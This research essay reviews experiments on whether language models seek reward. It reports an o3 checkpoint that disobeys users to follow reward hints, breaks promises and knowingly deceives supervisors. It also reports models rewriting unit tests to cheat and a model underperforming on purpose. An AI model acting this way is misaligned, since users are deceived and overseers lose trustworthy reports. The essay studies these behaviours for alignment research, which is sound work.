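Schoen's *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) tests behaviour more directly. The prompt contains an instruction to output a number and a stray field with a hint that an odd number will earn reward. Following the hint means disobeying the user. Schoen compared an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from o3's capabilities training, a late one and the o3 that OpenAI released. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two across different wordings of the instruction.

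The model ignored the hint when the field had a name that made the number undesirable, such as "cost" or "loss", which suggests it wasn't just following any conspicuous hint. During training it became more likely to follow fields called "score" or "grade". Schoen also wrote the hint in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language. By the end of training, the model could decode this version by reasoning alone, and then followed it.

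The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint after being told that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it to. It also sometimes did so after a warning that auditors would almost certainly check its answer. When threatened with a human reading its reasoning, the model sometimes concluded that the threat was a bluff because the dataset was probably too big for anyone to review.

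This is better evidence of reward-seeking than a hardcoded test, because the model's choice depended on what the hint meant for its score. But Schoen warns that the model may not believe what the prompt tells it. The model considers nearly every plausible interpretation, and may decide that the hint reveals the real task and that the prohibition is part of the puzzle. The experiment measures which interpretation the model leans towards and how that changes during training.

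Some early readers of o3's reasoning thought the late checkpoint wanted only reward on the current task, which would be relatively reassuring. Schoen replied that "we can't tell what it is". A model with a long-term goal might seek reward as a means to that goal and think about reward just as often. Researchers would normally try to tell these two kinds of model apart with an honesty test, in which a model can gain something now by revealing its misalignment. The late checkpoint responded to almost any such test by speculating at length about what its testers wanted it to think they wanted, and this reasoning could support nearly any conclusion.

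One commenter argued that the toy environment was already an honesty test. On this view, a model with long-term plans would be foolish to expose itself for the sake of an odd number, so the late checkpoint was probably close to wanting only the immediate reward. Schoen disagreed, saying that safety training had not yet given the model a reason to look aligned, and that the model could correctly expect nobody to carry out expensive retraining over such a small offence. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise expects developers to notice misbehaviour by models that pursue reward or similar ends, but says the misbehaviour may never be incriminating enough to make developers much more cautious. Schoen doubts that this particular model was covertly pursuing a long-term goal, but only because it was not yet capable enough at long tasks.

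The released o3's better behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Safety training may have weakened its interest in reward or taught it to recognise traps, and Schoen is confident that recognising traps explains much of its restraint in the toy environment. A prompt can describe a grader without convincing the model that the description is true, so OpenAI considers experiments that rely on such prompts unreliable as measurements and turned to changing the model's beliefs through training.

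## Can changing a model's beliefs about its grader separate the explanations?

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts from habit. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and others averse to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but got no food for it, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the others.

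It matters that no food came, because getting nasty pellets might have slowed down even a rat with a pure habit. Without pellets, a rat slows down only if it remembers that pressing brings the pellet and no longer wants the pellet, as Bouton explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021). A rat pressing from habit carries on, even though it would refuse the food. Training can produce either kind of rat. In experiments from Bouton's laboratory, rats that could earn food every time a tone sounded came to press from habit, while rats that could earn it on only half the tones did not.

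Researchers can change what a model believes earns reward, then see whether its behaviour changes before any real reward retrains it. Højmark and colleagues based their experiments on this idea.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Writing the new belief into the prompt works badly because the model may treat it as a trick, as with Schoen's odd-number hint. When one model had to choose between users' preferences and the grader's, it followed the users' preferences, reasoning that graders would reward it for doing so.

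Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled the belief through training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treat a false claim as fact, and trained the model under study to predict that text. Most of the claims concerned trivial Python style choices. One was that OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to code that builds lists with comprehensions, a compact one-line form, than to code that builds them with ordinary loops. Neither form is more correct, so a model has little reason to switch except to please someone. None of the documents showed an AI system adopting the preferred style, because the model might then have copied that behavior.

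Teaching the model one authority's preference at a time was misleading. In early trials, models trained to please a particular authority shifted their code by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' reasoning explained why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had learned that European Union law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about its users could learn what the grader rewards and assume that users want it too.

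The solution was to give the grader and users opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while another learns the reverse. Both copies read equal amounts of text about the grader and about users. If comprehensions are more common in the copy that thinks the grader likes them, that copy is going against what it believes users want, so a wish to please users can't explain the difference.

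### Measuring the gap

The team also applied the method to honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then can finish its coding job only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the opposite. Late in o3's capabilities training, the copy that thought the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that thought the grader wanted honesty. At an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

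To compare such results, Højmark and colleagues use the log-odds gap:

gap = log-odds of the behaviour when the grader favours it − log-odds when the grader opposes it

The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). For the promise task, this gives:

late checkpoint: ln(0.87 ÷ 0.13) − ln(0.09 ÷ 0.91) = 1.90 − (−2.31) ≈ 4.2

early checkpoint: ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) − ln(0.24 ÷ 0.76) = −0.41 − (−1.15) ≈ 0.7

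In other words, changing the model's belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training and by about 2 early on. Log-odds are useful because a behaviour that already occurs 98% of the time can rise by only two percentage points, however strongly the model responds.

Reward-seeking should produce a positive gap, while a reinforced habit should produce a gap near zero because both copies of the model behave the same way. A model that follows its developers' or users' intentions should show a negative gap when the grader disagrees with them. A gap near zero does not prove a habit, however, because a model might give both authorities equal weight or fail to recall the documents while it works.

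The late checkpoint already broke promises about as often before it read the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Its behaviour changed because of the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its starting level, perhaps because they all discuss honesty so much. This is another reason to compare the two copies with each other and not with the original model.

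In one transcript, chosen as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any lie as a failure, worked out that the grader only runs unit tests, called its own plan "explicit deception" and carried it out. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one on a second task, which involved falsifying regulatory reports.

### Checking the method on planted loyalties

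Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap identifies whom a model is trying to please by training three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, every comparison pointed to the authority that the model had learned to please. For example, when the grader's and users' tastes conflicted, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies.

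The user-pleasing model did worse, leaning slightly towards the grader over users on the other three sets of coding tasks. The researchers point out that gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader before they modified it, that it tends to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests, and that they instilled this loyalty less firmly than the other two. The model still leaned more towards users than the unmodified version did.

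These explanations are reasonable, but someone who didn't know the model's history would have misjudged it on three of the four sets of tasks. Comparing the gap across versions of the same model is therefore safer than relying on whether one model's gap is positive. The planted loyalties may also be shallower than anything a long training run produces. The team would like to build models whose loyalty it can raise by known amounts, to check the size of the gap as well as its direction.

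### The trend during o3's training

The main results compare four checkpoints from early to late in o3's capabilities training. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law that served as a control. It then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew against all three of its rivals, while the gaps between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply been better at absorbing documents or at remembering them during longer reasoning, one would expect those gaps to have grown too. The researchers examined these and other explanations and found none that adequately accounted for the trend.

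The increase was strong on the short Python problems and the promise task, but weaker and mixed on a set of real programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. For some pairings in those two settings, the gap may have shrunk slightly. The models may have sought reward less there or recalled the documents less often, but the researchers don't know which.

### Models trained to cheat

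Redwood Research supplied Højmark and colleagues with two models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. Both had been rewarded in training for any program that passed the unit tests, and had learned to cheat by rewriting the test files. The team gave them the same documents as before and compared them with the unmodified models.

On the short Python problems, the average gap in the use of comprehensions, in favour of the grader, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The cheating models generally had larger gaps on the other tasks too, except Kimi K2.5 on the promise task.

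A narrow habit of rewriting tests cannot explain this, because the documents never mentioned rewriting tests and using a list comprehension is unrelated to it. Training that rewarded cheating seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. Gaming is therefore some evidence of reward-seeking, at least in models that were heavily rewarded for gaming during training.

Specification gaming is a poor guide to how much a model seeks reward, though. Both models rewrite tests, yet one has a gap of 86 points and the other 15. Some of that difference may come from the documents, which describe OpenAI's grader and leadership and may mean less to a model from another company. But Redwood independently had the impression that the gpt-oss-120b version learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly.

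### What a gap leaves open

The researchers draw conclusions about the original models from tests on altered copies. They assume that the training documents changed only the intended beliefs, but they did not compare the copies with the originals on a wide range of unrelated prompts. This kind of training can have odd effects. When the team tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn things if it scored high on a capabilities test, the model sometimes concluded that this had already happened. It then did badly on purpose because it believed it was no longer capable of doing well.

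Documents about one authority may also be more convincing than documents about another. That could bias a single gap, but it can't easily explain why the gap grows between checkpoints trained on the same documents. The team needed many attempts to make the method work, so a small gap in an unfamiliar model might only mean that the documents were ineffective. More capable models may also detect that someone has edited their beliefs. Inserting the belief into the model's chain of thought instead would take fewer resources, but it would miss reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

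The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so we can't infer from the results how strongly the released version of o3 seeks reward. The researchers also didn't test every authority a model might follow. For instance, OpenAI's published rules for its models might influence o3 more than the grader does.

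A positive gap also doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. To test this, the team has proposed changing a different belief, about whether graders can affect the model's supposed long-term goal. If the model pleases graders only to protect that goal, it should stop trying to please a grader that can't affect it, whereas a model that wants approval for its own sake should keep trying.

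A sceptic could object that doing what graders check may itself be a reinforced habit. Training may have rewarded the model for working out what gets checked and doing it, until it does so routinely without pursuing any goal. Redwood Research makes the related point that a model can behave as though it seeks reward without reasoning about reward each time, because it can reuse earlier conclusions.

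The sceptic is right that the experiment doesn't show that the model desires anything, since even a bandit network that reads a label naming the good lever would pass a test like this. But the model's routine depends on its beliefs about the grader, so it isn't a reinforced habit as defined here. Such a routine can lead a model to deceive a supervisor when the model believes the grader will reward the result, which is a practical problem whether or not the model wants anything.

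### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look for signs of the grader in a model's internal activity. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder turns that activity into short English descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports on tens of thousands of training episodes, each sampled at fifty points. In around 5% of episodes, the descriptions indicated awareness of a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. Anthropic calls these results preliminary and does not trust the exact rates.

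A model can be aware of a grader without acting to please it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a more direct test on another version of that model. Anthropic identified patterns of internal activity associated with being graded and suppressed them while the model worked on coding tasks. The model then earned less reward and did less of three things that its graders had probably encouraged: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, advertising its good conduct, and declaring that it had followed the user's instructions.

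This is good evidence that awareness of the grader affected the model's behaviour, though mostly in superficial ways. Its solutions stayed much the same, and Anthropic saw no severe increase in misaligned behaviour. Other features of the training tasks also mattered. When Anthropic edited the prompts to look more like real use, the same mannerisms became less common even though awareness of the grader fell only modestly.

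Anthropic also found that grader awareness increased during training, mainly in coding tasks where the company thought the grader was easiest to exploit. A monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged far fewer cases, so much of this awareness may not appear in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic did not consider the findings a cause for concern about the model's alignment, and its *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties.

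Changing a model's beliefs about what its grader favors could show whether a behavior comes from reward-seeking or is a habit triggered by tasks that look graded. If the model came to believe that the grader now marks the behavior down, a reward-seeker should drop it, while a model that merely associates it with graded tasks should keep it. Suppressing the model's awareness of a grader can't distinguish the two explanations, because the behavior would weaken in either case.

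### Turner's criteria for a reward optimizer

None of these results would settle Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. Turner's published conditions for proving it wrong require a credible published result in which a system chooses reward without the task more than 70% of the time. Standard reinforcement learning must have produced this preference, without instructions to maximize reward or training on demonstrations of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function, altering stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

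The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of trials, but doing so both completed the task and earned the reward that the model expected, so this is not the choice that Turner describes. The experiments on coding style don't separate reward from the task either, since a program can work equally well with loops or comprehensions. The models that rewrite their tests come closer, because they interfere with part of the process that scores them, but Højmark and colleagues did not offer them a choice between reward without a finished task and a finished task without reward.

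The condition about training is closer to being met. The o3 checkpoints became more responsive to the grader during ordinary capabilities training. The documents the team added later described what graders reward, with no instruction to pursue it.

Turner also made a stricter prediction, that even if a reward optimizer appears, reinforcement learning alone won't have caused it. To count against this prediction, the result would also have to appear in a model that had never been trained on text about AI, or persist after researchers had reliably removed the stereotype of the misbehaving AI. A convincing analysis tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone would also count against it. The rise across o3's checkpoints suggests that reinforcement learning contributed, but the model may have first learned the idea of pursuing reward from its training text.
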